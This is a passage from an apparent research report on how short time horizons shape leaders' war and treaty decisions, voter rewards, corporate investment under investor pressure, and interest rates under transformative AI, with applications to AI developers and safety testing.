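The model that Conconi and colleagues use explains the pattern in the table by voters' power to remove leaders, rather than by a short horizon making leaders aggressive. It treats relations between two countries as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played by leaders, who feel only part of the harm from war but enjoy being in office. Every leader discounts the future at the same rate and still cares about the country after leaving office. A leader in a final term has one less reason to keep the peace, because voters can no longer remove them for breaking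 it.

Suppose that a successful surprise attack would gain a country 20 percent of its wealth, and that using force costs it 15 percent each time. After an attack, the two countries fight in every later period. If the leader felt the whole cost, peace would hold with a discount factor of at least 0.25 per period. A leader who feels only 30 percent of the cost needs a discount factor of 0.78. If voters will remove any leader who attacks, and the leader values each period in office as much as 10 percent of the country's wealth, the threshold drops to 0.52. A leader with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore keep the peace while eligible for reelection but attack in a final term, even though the leader's patience hadn't changed.

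Evidence from a narrower period supports the finding. Zeigler and colleagues studied 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000 and found that reaching a final term raised a leader's likelihood of starting a conflict by more than 50 percent. Recessions also strongly raised that likelihood, but only for leaders who could still run and so had an election to win by distracting the public.

Carter and Nordstrom (2017), by contrast, found in *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict* that leaders who could not run again started fewer conflicts on average than those who could. They recorded term limits separately for each leader and year. The difference appeared among leaders with dovish views but not among hawks. Term limits may therefore free leaders to follow their own preferences, in which case the average effect would depend on how many doves a sample includes.

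The findings may also differ because the studies counted different things. Zeigler and colleagues counted pairs of countries, each with an aggressor and a target, so a single leader appears once for every possible target. Carter and Nordstrom counted leaders. Disputes are also few, so it is unsurprising that the sign of the effect can change between studies. The evidence does not establish that term limits reliably cause aggression.

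Leaders in their final term may also be less able to make threats that other states believe. Fearon argued that a democratic leader's threats are believable because voters will punish a leader who backs down. Haynes (2012), in *Lame Ducks and Coercive Diplomacy*, tested this on every militarized dispute that a presidential democracy had started since the Second World War. Targets were more likely to resist when the president could not run again, but the outcomes of the crises did not seem to depend on whether the president could run. Haynes could study only the threats that presidents chose to make. If final-term presidents made no threats when they expected resistance, his data would understate how weak their position was.

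### How a leader might lose power

Leaders who lose an election usually retire, whereas those ousted in a coup can face prison, exile or death. *The Politics of Diversion* separates these dangers and finds that short time horizons are associated with more aggressive behavior abroad only when leaders risk losing office unconstitutionally.

Two leaders with the same time horizon could make different choices about war if losing power would harm one more than the other. Suppose a short war would reduce a leader's chance of losing power from 40 to 25 percent but would do the leader 5 units of harm in other ways. If losing power would do 10 units of harm, the lower risk is worth only 1.5 units and the leader stays at peace. If it would do 100 units of harm, the lower risk is worth 15 units and the leader fights.

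Zeigler and colleagues also describe research by Chiozza and Goemans, published in 2003, which found that leaders became *less* likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office grew. It also found that a greater risk of an international crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. Because each risk affects the other, a simple correlation between them is hard to interpret. For example, a coup plotter may strike because a war is going badly, and a neighbor may start a conflict with a leader who already looks weak.

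A diversionary war is one that a leader starts to distract the public or improve their chances of staying in power. In *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) complain that almost no studies of such wars had allowed for conflict and a leader's risk of losing office affecting each other. They add that most studies used countries as their unit of analysis, although the theory is about leaders. If a country changed presidents in June and fought a war in October, a yearly record could link the war to the insecurity of the president who had already left.

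An American president who expects to lose the next election has much less to fear than a general who expects a coup. *The Politics of Diversion* suggests that the leader of an unstable autocracy is more likely to act desperately abroad than the leader of a secure democracy, even if both expect to be gone within a year.

### Treaties that bind a successor

A short horizon can make it easier to sign a binding agreement. *Thinking Ahead* (Blake 2013) studied international investment agreements, in which governments promise to treat foreign investors fairly and often let them bring claims before an international tribunal. A stricter agreement makes the promise more believable but leaves the government less freedom to change its policies.

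Blake argues that a government that expects to be in power for many years tries to keep more freedom because it will have to live with the restrictions, while one that expects to leave soon can benefit from the new investment and leave the lawsuits to its successors.

A treaty might bring a government benefits worth 1 a year from the start and costs of 3 a year from the tenth year onward. The government gains by signing only if its effective discount rate is above 11 percent a year. Leaders who discount the future at 3 percent a year would refuse if they expected to rule forever, but they would sign if they faced a 15 percent yearly risk of losing office and did not care what happened after they left.

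This fits the survey of American trade policy-makers, in which the more patient ones were more put off by the chance that their own country would break a treaty. But investment agreements are a special case because developing countries sign them hoping to attract capital soon. An agreement to slow AI development would bring the costs first and the benefits later, which in the example reverses the effect of patience.

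Blake's evidence also cannot establish causation. Governments that expect to lose power often run unstable countries, and investors may demand stricter terms from those countries whatever their leaders want.

Term limits may help cooperation too. In a 2017 revision of their paper, Conconi and colleagues mention an earlier model by Conconi and Sahuguet in which two leaders face elections at different times and voters pay most attention to recent results. The leaders can help each other win by taking turns making concessions, each doing so when the other has an election coming. This suits both leaders but gets in the way of the cooperation that would be best for their countries. If neither leader can run again, they no longer have this incentive.

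### What voters reward

Leaders who want to stay in power need to know whether voters will reward them for protecting the future. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending, which pays people after a disaster, won votes for the president's party. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no effect on the vote on average.

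They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Impatience is therefore an incomplete explanation, because spending that saves seven times its cost before the next election ought to appeal even to voters who look only four years ahead.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons. Relief mostly goes to individuals as direct payments, while preparedness benefits everyone in an area. Voters see relief checks arrive and rescues on the news, but they can't see the damage that a levee prevented. If the levee prevents a flood ten years later, the president who funded it may have left office long before. Voters may also care less about the future, but they would vote in much the same way if they cared a great deal and lacked information.

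The comparison tracks each county over time and removes nationwide changes in each election, so it would miss any votes that a president won across the country by being known as careful and well prepared. Counties also do not receive money at random. Healy and Malhotra cite work by Garrett and Sobel that attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief payments to politics rather than need.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* concludes that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than legislators typically assume. If so, some politicians neglect the future because they misjudge the public, and they could win votes by publicizing what they have done to prepare for disasters.

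AI safety work, like a levee, succeeds when something does not happen, so a president who prevented an AI disaster might get no more credit than one who was lucky. The early benefits of AI are more like disaster relief, because people can see a new medicine or a tax cut and connect it with whoever is in office.

### Declining powers that wait

The longest historical treatment of time horizons between rivals is *Over the Horizon* (2017) by the political scientist David Edelstein. He asks why established powers so often help a rising state that might later threaten them. Powell's bargaining model suggests that a declining state with a long horizon has a reason to attack early. Edelstein answers that leaders of declining states usually have shorter horizons and do not know what the rising state will want once it is strong.

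He calls their problem a "now-or-later" dilemma. Confronting a rising state early is easier because it is still weak, but the burden is certain and the threat may never appear. Waiting gives time to learn its intentions, but it means facing a stronger opponent if those intentions are hostile. Meanwhile, trade with the rising state is profitable, and its help may be useful against more urgent enemies. A rising state that looks far ahead also has reason to cooperate, since it will be in a better position later.

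To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose that confronting a rising state today means a loss of 10. If its rulers turn out to be hostile, which is 50 percent likely, dealing with them in 15 years will mean a loss of 40. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 20 before discounting. A patient government that discounts at 3 percent a year values that loss at 12.8 and acts now, while one that discounts at 10 percent values it at 4.5 and waits. If the danger is only five years away, the expected loss is 12.1 even at 10 percent, so the less patient government also acts now. Cooperation that depends on a short horizon should therefore end as the threat gets closer or clearer.

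Edelstein looks for this pattern in four cases. One is Germany, which became the strongest state in continental Europe when it united in 1871, yet its neighbors did not join forces against it for two decades. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, insisted that Germany was satisfied with its borders. Russia signed agreements with him, and Britain worried more about Russia and France. After Bismarck fell from power in 1890, his successors let the treaty with Russia lapse and later began building a large navy. France and Russia became allies by 1894, and Britain settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

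Much of this fits, but Bismarck's diplomacy is a rival explanation. He worked hard to keep France isolated and to avoid frightening Britain, so other governments may have judged correctly that Germany was not a danger while he ran it. A long horizon can also encourage war. In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German army, argued that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better, because he feared Russia's growing strength.

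Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900 had the best outcome of the four cases. Britain accepted American demands for arbitration over Venezuela's border, gave up its right to a share in any canal across Central America, and withdrew warships from the region. A dispute over Alaska's boundary was also settled largely in America's favor. With a war in South Africa and rivals closer to home, British leaders had little attention to spare for a country that might overtake them decades later.

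British leaders could also have made these concessions with a very long horizon. Canada was nearly impossible to defend, and a government thinking about 1940 might well have wanted to be friends with the country that would become the strongest power. Shared language and political institutions made American intentions easier to trust. The concessions alone cannot show whether they were neglecting the distant future or planning for it.

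Edelstein argues that between the world wars, leaders facing economic trouble at home put off the certain sacrifices of confronting Germany because the threat was still uncertain. In the 1920s, American loans helped the German economy recover, and Britain and France brought the country back into European diplomacy. Cooperation continued after Hitler took power. Britain agreed in 1935 to a German navy up to 35 percent the size of its own, and accepted the breakup of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Britain promised to defend Poland only after German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

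Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue instead, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), that British leaders recognized the German threat in the 1930s and made concessions to gain time to rearm. On that reading, Britain accepted short-term losses to be stronger later, as a patient government would. Cabinet papers can help decide between the two accounts, but politicians rarely write down that they are leaving a problem to their successors.

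In the last case, the United States tried at first to continue its wartime cooperation with the Soviet Union. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. Disputes over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey then persuaded American leaders that Soviet aims were hostile, and by 1947 President Truman had committed the country to containing Soviet power. The change took about two years, compared with decades for imperial Germany. But the United States in 1945 was the richest and strongest country and the only one with nuclear weapons, so it is an awkward example of a declining power.

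With only four cases, historians cannot separate the effect of a short horizon from that of uncertainty about intentions or a more urgent enemy, since these usually occurred together. Historians also have to infer a government's horizon from its actions and statements, and the argument becomes circular if they treat cooperation itself as evidence of a short horizon. There is also a selection problem, because the cases exclude any state that its rivals stopped before it became a great power.

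In three of the four cases, the cooperation turned to hostility after trade and loans had helped some of the rising states grow stronger. Cooperation driven by short horizons can therefore keep one decade peaceful but make the next more dangerous.

### How distance changes what leaders see

In all of these studies, a payoff carries less weight the more distant it is. Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport argue in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012) that distance also changes how people picture the payoff. They draw on construal level theory from psychology, according to which people think about distant events in terms of general purposes and near events in terms of practical details. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks of celebrating with friends, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there.

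Applied to foreign policy, the theory suggests that leaders judge a distant plan by how desirable it is and a near one by how feasible it is. In a separate article, *The Long and Short of It*, Rapport used this idea to explain why American officials planned the 2003 invasion of Iraq in detail but gave little practical thought to what would follow. In this account, they saw the invasion as a set of tasks and postwar Iraq as a goal.

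Ordinary discounting does not produce this result. Suppose an agreement to share the gains from AI would bring benefits of 10 and practical difficulties of 7, all in the same future year. Discounting shrinks both figures in the same proportion, so the agreement looks worthwhile however far off that year is. But if leaders count distant difficulties at half their real size and imminent ones at double, the agreement appears to be worth 6.5 at first and −4 when the time comes to carry it out. Leaders would therefore sign the agreement but later refuse to let inspectors into their data centers.

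If Krebs and Rapport are right, a longer term in office would not be enough to make leaders plan well for abundance. A patient president could value abundance highly and still never ask who would own the robots or how everyone else would get an income. Working through those details early would help more than a longer term.

The psychology behind the argument is now in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of its basic experiments with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. In the test of distance in time, 2,941 of them imagined doing everyday actions either soon or much later, and chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of those actions. The original 1998 study had found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, which means that the average person thinking about the distant future chose more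 abstract descriptions than about 82 percent of those thinking about the near future. The new study found a difference of 0.08, which lowers that figure to about 53 percent.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, blames the failure on inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also presents a reanalysis and a new experiment that do show an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether distance changes people's decisions, which matters more for foreign policy. Still, their study was much larger than the original and found a difference close to zero on the theory's central prediction, so the theory is a weak basis for explaining what governments do. Officials may have planned badly for postwar Iraq for simpler reasons, such as optimism or disputes between departments.

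### When a short horizon leads to peace

Some of the conflict between these findings disappears once we account for when each choice brings its benefits. A leader with a short horizon gives most weight to the earliest results, whether they favor peace or war.

Short horizons can make leaders more aggressive or more cooperative, depending on when the costs and benefits of conflict arrive. If a raid would gain a leader 3 today and cost 1 a year from then on, a leader with an effective discount rate above 33 percent a year would launch it. The same leader would avoid a confrontation with a rising power that would cost 3 today and bring 1 a year in added security. A historian who studied only the raid would therefore conclude that short horizons cause aggression, when studying the confrontation would suggest that they cause cooperation. Edelstein's declining powers mostly faced choices like the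 confrontation, while a ruler who hopes a quick victory will prevent a coup faces one like the raid.

Leaders' choices also depend on what happens to them when they lose power and whether voters can still punish them. Studies of term limits mix these influences, because a final term both shortens a leader's horizon and removes the next election. An ideal study would vary leaders' remaining time in office while keeping the threat of punishment constant, but constitutions rarely provide that comparison. Countries with different term lengths come close, but they differ in many other ways.

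Short time horizons may encourage some kinds of cooperation and discourage others. A short-sighted government may avoid an expensive confrontation with a rival in AI, and may even sell the rival advanced chips, because the income arrives now and any danger comes later. Edelstein's cases include a good deal of this kind of cooperation. An agreement to slow down and share the eventual gains would require both sides to give up an advantage today, so a leader who would happily sell the chips might be especially reluctant to sign it.

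## Statistical evidence on investor pressure and company investment

Companies are easier to study than governments, because there are thousands of them and the listed ones publish accounts. Stein's model predicts that managers who care about today's share price will cut investments that outsiders cannot see. Studies using several methods have mostly found such cuts, but the cuts appear to do little harm to the economy as a whole.

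### Listed and unlisted companies

If the stock market makes companies impatient, private companies should invest more than listed ones. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones that looked similar. The data covered around 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

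In an early version of the study, summarized by NYU Stern, private companies invested nearly 10 percent of their assets each year, compared with 4 percent for listed companies. When their opportunities changed, private companies also adjusted their investment 3.4 times as much as similar listed ones.

The difference in investment between listed and private companies was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. That supports the short-termism explanation, since the pattern would not obviously arise just because listed companies were older or more cautious. But the comparison assumes that private companies with few owners face less short-term pressure and do not differ from listed ones in any other important way. Companies choose whether to list, and the owners of a company that has finished its main expansion may list it because they want to sell. Its investment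 would then have slowed anyway.

Shai Bernstein got around this problem in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) by comparing companies that went public with companies that applied to do so and then withdrew. Many withdraw because the stock market has fallen since they applied, which has little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ index in the weeks after companies applied to separate the effect of listing from the reasons for it.

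The quality of companies' own innovation, judged by their patents, declined after they went public. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But the companies also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so part of the change was in where they got their ideas. Some inventors may have left because they had become rich enough to start their own companies, which would have happened even with very patient shareholders.

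### When executives can sell

In Stein's model, managers cut investment because they plan to sell shares soon. Executives often receive shares that they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used these dates to measure how much a chief executive stood to gain or lose from the current share price.

Research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. Companies also issued more positive earnings guidance in those quarters, and analysts raised their forecasts. A shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the slower spending growth, because companies had usually set the vesting dates several years earlier.

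This is close to a direct test of Stein's mechanism, and the result matched his prediction. It is weaker evidence of how much harm is done, since a project delayed from March to July because the boss is selling shares in April costs shareholders far less than an abandoned one.

### Research that takes too long

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* whether private companies avoid slow projects. They studied cancer drugs because how long these take to test depends on the patients. A trial in people with advanced cancer can show fairly soon whether a drug prolongs life, while a trial of early treatment or prevention may need many more years. Budish and colleagues found that private research was skewed toward the shorter trials and that many years of life were at stake.

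They give two possible reasons: the patent system and impatience. Drug companies usually apply for a patent before testing begins, and the patent lasts 20 years from then. A five-year trial leaves 15 years of protected sales, and a 15-year trial leaves five. If the drug would earn $1 billion a year, a company with a discount rate of zero would expect three times as much from the shorter trial. At 10 percent a year, the shorter trial is worth more than five times as much. The patent system alone would steer even a perfectly patient company away from prevention, and discounting strengthens that bias.

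The remedies also differ. Budish and colleagues consider changing the design of patents, subsidizing neglected research, and letting trials rely on early signs of success instead of survival, none of which requires anyone to become more patient.

### Clustering just above the forecast

Investment analysts publish forecasts of large companies' profits, and the financial press reports whether the companies met them. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) compared American companies' profits with the median forecast from the start of the same financial year. If luck alone decided the result, about as many companies would just miss the forecast as just meet it. From 2003 to 2018, companies in his data were 1.8 times as likely to finish within 10 percent above the forecast as within 10 percent below it.

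Terry then looked for other differences between companies on either side of the line. His main sample included around 1,500 companies from 1990 to 2018, which together did about half of America's research and development (R&D) in 2018.

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in R&D spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending, including advertising | 3.5 points lower |
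| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | 2.0 points lower, which could be chance |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that one of them leaves within a year | 2.8 points lower |
| Share-price return around the announcement | 4.4 points higher |

Accounting rules help explain which spending companies cut under investor pressure. A company must subtract the full cost of research from its profits in the year it spends the money, but it spreads the cost of a factory over the factory's life. Canceling $100 million of research therefore adds $100 million to this year's profits before tax, while canceling a $100 million factory that would last 20 years adds only about $5 million. The rules can't fully explain the pattern, though, because Edmans and colleagues also found slower growth in capital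 spending.

A company might also have relabeled its research instead of cutting it. The patent evidence makes this less likely, since relabeling would not reduce the number of inventions. Managers also had good reason to care about the line, given what happened to their pay and jobs when they fell just short.

Terry warns that the differences in the table are signs that something is distorting behavior near the forecast, not the effects of meeting it. Companies that just meet a forecast may even have better prospects than those that just miss, because a company with a large research budget can more easily trim a little to meet the forecast. If worried companies on both sides of the line have cut research, comparing the two sides will miss the cuts common to both.

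### Scaling the effect up to the economy

To estimate the total effect, Terry built a model of the whole economy and chose its settings so that simulated companies resembled the real ones. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programs for the prestige, so left alone they would spend more than shareholders want. Boards respond by penalizing managers who miss the profit forecast. A manager then treats each extra dollar of research as costing

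1 − φ + θf,

where φ is the personal benefit from a dollar of research, θ is the penalty for missing the forecast, and f is the increase in the chance of missing it for each extra dollar spent.

In a simple version of the model, the board can set the penalty so that θf equals φ. The manager then sees the true cost of research and chooses the amount that is best for shareholders. This doesn't work perfectly in the full version, where managers know more about this year's profits than analysts do. Managers who see that profits will be close to the analysts' forecast cut good research to meet it, so boards use a milder penalty.

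Terry estimates φ at about 9 percent and the average effect of the penalty at 2.4 percent. Managers therefore treat $100 of research as costing about $91 without the pressure and $93 with it. Even with the pressure, managers on average want more research than their shareholders would like. Removing it would lower the average company's value by about 1.25 percent.

Society would gain, however, because other companies learn from each new invention and customers get some of the benefit. Without the pressure, the American economy would grow about 0.047 percentage points faster than its baseline rate of 2 percent a year, making it roughly 1.2 percent larger after 25 years. Terry estimates that the gain in welfare would equal that from a permanent increase in consumption of about 1.1 percent. When he changed the assumptions or the sample, the extra growth ranged from 0.018 to 0.06 percentage points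 and was highest for companies that do the most research.

Terry's estimate depends on the assumption that managers like research too much. In Stein's model, managers don't have this preference, and the pressure makes shareholders poorer. Both theories predict a cluster of companies just above the forecast, so we can't tell from the cluster which theory is right. Terry himself says his results are consistent with some of the pressure coming from investors who cannot see inside companies. The difference matters for an AI company because, on Terry's account, the board wants the pressure and would resist attempts to remove it.

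### The decline that never came

Critics have complained for more than four decades that American companies are too impatient. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan (2017) reasoned that if the critics were right, companies that neglected long-term investment in the 1980s should have had poor profits by the 2000s. Investors who funded neglected long-term projects, for example through venture capital, should also have earned unusually high returns year after year. Kaplan found little evidence of either. Company profits and share prices were both high.

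Investors' willingness to fund companies without profits is especially hard for the critics to explain. Biotechnology companies that are ten years from selling a drug have raised large sums on the stock market, though an investor who cared only about the next quarter would have no reason to buy their shares.

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a related case in Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*. American corporate research has grown faster than the economy. Investment in buildings and machinery has weakened across the industrialized West, including in countries where stock markets matter less. Roe thinks manufacturing's move to Asia is a likelier cause than stock-market short-termism.

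Roe also defends share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, against critics who say they come at the expense of the future. He argues that the sellers usually reinvest the cash, often in smaller companies that need capital more. He accepts that some short-termism exists, but considers it minor. In a survey he cites, 78 percent of executives said they would give up some value to make earnings steadier, but only 2 percent said they would make a large sacrifice.

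Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, acknowledge that research spending rose from $31 billion in 1980 to $297 billion in 2013, before adjusting for inflation. But they also used share prices and expected payouts to estimate how heavily investors discounted the future of individual companies, and found that discounting increased over the same period. Discounting was heavier for companies whose shareholders traded often, and lighter for those that invested more or gave chief executives long-term pay.

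Even a small increase in discounting can matter. Sampson and Shi cite Davies and colleagues' example of a project that costs $60 and pays $10 at the end of every year. The project pays for itself in year 9 at an ordinary discount rate, in year 15 with an extra 5 percent of discounting, and never with an extra 10 percent.

High share prices do not rule out growing impatience among investors, because interest rates also affect prices. A share that will pay $5 next year, with payouts growing at 2 percent a year, is worth 5/(r − 0.02), where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 10 percent, the share is worth $62.50. If lower interest rates take 4 percentage points off the discount rate while greater impatience adds 2, r drops to 8 percent and the share's value rises by a third, to about $83.

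Sampson and Shi's measure of impatience can also rise when investors are afraid. It rose after the dot-com crash and the financial crisis, when investors had good reason to doubt that companies would deliver what they promised. Sampson and Shi tried to allow for risk, but no one can observe how risky investors thought a company was.

Kaplan and Roe argue persuasively against the claim that short-termism has gravely damaged the American economy, but their arguments are weaker against an effect as small as Terry's. If annual growth is 0.047 percentage points slower for 40 years, the economy ends up about 2 percent smaller than it would have been, a difference too small to see in a chart of national profits.

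### McKinsey's long-term companies

A much larger estimate comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barton, Manyika and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism*, scored 615 large and medium-sized American companies on five signs of a long horizon and compared each with others in its industry. A company scored well if it

- invested a lot relative to the wear on its existing assets,
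- had profits that reflected cash coming in more than accounting choices,
- did not raise profits much faster than sales,
- sometimes missed earnings targets by less than two cents a share, instead of always just beating them, and
- did not raise earnings per share faster than actual earnings, as buybacks can.

The index classed 164 of the companies as long-term. Between 2001 and 2014, their revenue grew 47 percent more than that of the other 451, and their earnings grew 36 percent more. By 2014 they were spending almost 50 percent more on research than the others. They kept increasing that spending through the financial crisis, even though their market value fell 38 percent, compared with 34 percent for the others.

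Barton and colleagues calculated that the American economy could have produced an extra $1 trillion over a decade if every company had created jobs as fast as the long-term group. They say their method cannot show whether long-term behavior caused that group's success.

There is good reason to suspect that much of the causation ran the other way, from a company's success to its rating on the index. Suppose two companies are identical until one has a lucky hit with a new product. That company now has cash to invest, its sales are rising quickly, and it doesn't have to strain for the last cent of earnings at the end of the year, so it will tend to be rated long-term. The other has to cut costs to survive and will be rated short-term, although both began with the same horizon.

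Barton and colleagues concede that a similar effect may occur across whole industries, where growing profits encourage companies to look ahead and hard times discourage them. Comparing companies only with their industry peers removes that problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck on individual companies.

The choice of companies also biases the results in favor of the long-term group. All 615 had continuous revenue data from 2000 to 2015, so the sample excludes any company that bet everything on a distant project and went bankrupt in 2008. The $1 trillion figure is questionable too, because some of the winners' growth must have come from taking customers from their rivals, which not every company can do at once.

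Terry's much smaller estimate is more believable. It also depends on strong assumptions, but he states them explicitly and shows how much the estimate changes under different ones.

### The fight over quarterly reports

If quarterly reporting makes managers neglect the future, an obvious remedy is to let companies report less often. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed allowing this. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies file one midyear report instead of three quarterly ones, along with their annual report.

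The SEC required listed companies to report twice a year from 1955 until 1970, when it adopted the present quarterly system. In 2018 President Trump asked it to consider returning to twice-yearly reporting, and he raised the idea again in 2025. The proposal had not become a rule by late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harm.

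FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that encourages long-term investing, supports the change as a step against short-termism. More modestly, the SEC expects companies to save time and money and reveal less to competitors, though investors would wait longer for information. Uncertain investors may then demand a higher return, which would raise companies' cost of capital and discourage the investment that supporters hope for. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors giving companies the choice, cites an SEC estimate that each company would save roughly $198,000 a year. It rejects the claim that quarterly reporting has caused short-termism.

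The proposal for less frequent earnings reports has drawn more opposition than any other federal rule proposal, writes Zach (2026) in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports warnings from the CFA Institute and groups representing financial advisers that investors would be less equally informed and face higher costs. CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, thinks any short-termism probably comes from a mixture of market forces that less frequent reports may not affect.

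The history of the quarterly report supports that view. Park's *Do the Securities Laws Promote Short-Termism?* (2020) reports that the New York Stock Exchange required quarterly earnings decades before the SEC did, without much complaint about impatience. The pressure began once analysts' forecasts became widespread and investors started judging companies against them. Marcie Frost, who runs CalPERS, a large California pension fund, would therefore discourage companies from issuing quarterly earnings forecasts. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026) quotes her and endorses her position.

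Terry's evidence also supports this. He compared full-year profits with full-year forecasts, and companies' profits still clustered just above the forecasts. Dropping two of the interim reports would not change those annual targets. Many companies would probably keep announcing quarterly earnings anyway, and Rice Business notes that the official quarterly filing rarely contains earnings news that investors have not already heard.

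### From ordinary companies to AI developers

The leading AI developers include listed companies such as Google and Meta, as well as companies that stayed private for years while raising enormous sums. These private developers differ from the more patient private companies in Asker and colleagues' study, which had few owners and were under less pressure from outsiders. A private AI developer that sells new shares every year or so avoids quarterly reports, but it still has to impress investors each time, much as the invented company Alder did.

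Terry's mechanism applies poorly to a young developer that loses billions of dollars a year and has no profit target to hit. If the developer later goes public and makes money, profit targets will matter more, and Bernstein's results suggest it might also lose some of its best researchers around then.

Accounting rules could matter for the listed companies. Google can spread the cost of a data center over many years, but it has to deduct a safety researcher's salary from profit right away. In a year when profit looked likely to fall just short of its target, trimming the research team would raise that year's profit far more than delaying the data center.

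Fortune (2025) points out that Amazon, Google and Meta have reported earnings every quarter and still spent billions a year on projects that may never make money. But these companies are unusually protected from investor pressure, because their older businesses produce a lot of cash and the founders of Google and Meta hold enough votes to ignore unhappy shareholders.

High research spending is also weaker evidence of patience in AI than in other industries. A drug company that spends heavily on research is usually giving up profits now for sales a decade away, so Kaplan and Roe can fairly use such spending against the critics. An AI developer may spend just as heavily to beat a rival's model within months. Its accounts would make it look patient, even though it was spending to improve its near-term position.

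The cancer research has a closer parallel in AI safety testing, because a long test uses up a new model's lead over its rivals much as a long trial uses up a drug's patent. If the model will be the best available for 12 months, a three-month test takes a quarter of that time, however patient the company is. Early signs that a slow line of safety research was working could help keep it funded, as they might for cancer prevention, but researchers would first have to agree on what those signs are.

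Roe's most useful point for AI is his distinction between harm that a company later suffers itself and harm that falls on others. The people running a factory that pollutes a river may have very long horizons but never expect to suffer the harm themselves. Many of the dangers of AI would likewise fall on people outside the company.

A hypothetical developer worth $20 billion could spend $1 billion on a safety test that would remove a 2 percent chance of an accident causing $500 billion of damage. The test is worth $10 billion to society. But the company can lose at most its own $20 billion, so the test is worth only $400 million to its owners, and they skip it even with a discount rate of zero. They would pay for the test if they stood to lose at least $50 billion, which is more than the company is worth.

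## What market prices say about distant AI profits

Investors put a price on distant payoffs when they buy long-term bonds. If an inflation-protected government bond that will pay $100 in 30 years sells for $41 today, its buyers accept a return of 3 percent a year above inflation. That return, the real interest rate, measures how much less investors value a safe dollar that arrives later.

Most asset prices reflect both how steeply buyers discount the future and how likely they think a payoff is. Suppose a share will pay $100 in ten years if a company succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that it sells for $19. Its buyers may discount the future at 10 percent a year and give the company a 50 percent chance of success, or they may be sure it will succeed and discount at 18 percent. There is little doubt that government bonds will pay, so their prices are a better guide to discounting.

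Even a safe bond's return is not a pure measure of impatience, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save. The standard relation, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is pure impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one date to another. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, which matches Drexler's logarithmic utility, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent.

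### Abundance and catastrophe

That calculation comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, who use growth of 30 percent a year as their benchmark for advanced AI that goes well. They argue that the prospect of AI causing human extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, much as exit risk adds to a leader's discount rate.

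Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

In the illustration below, consumption grows by 1 percent a year unless abundance begins in ten years, in which case it grows by 30 percent a year from then on. The other assumptions are the same as before.

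| Chance that abundance begins in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond keeps its full value if abundance doesn't arrive, and buyers will pay for that possibility. The figures for extinction are almost the same until the chance gets close to 100 percent. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not sure of either outcome, but they could still give one of them a 10 percent chance.

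Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent tests than data points, and none includes growth anywhere near 30 percent.

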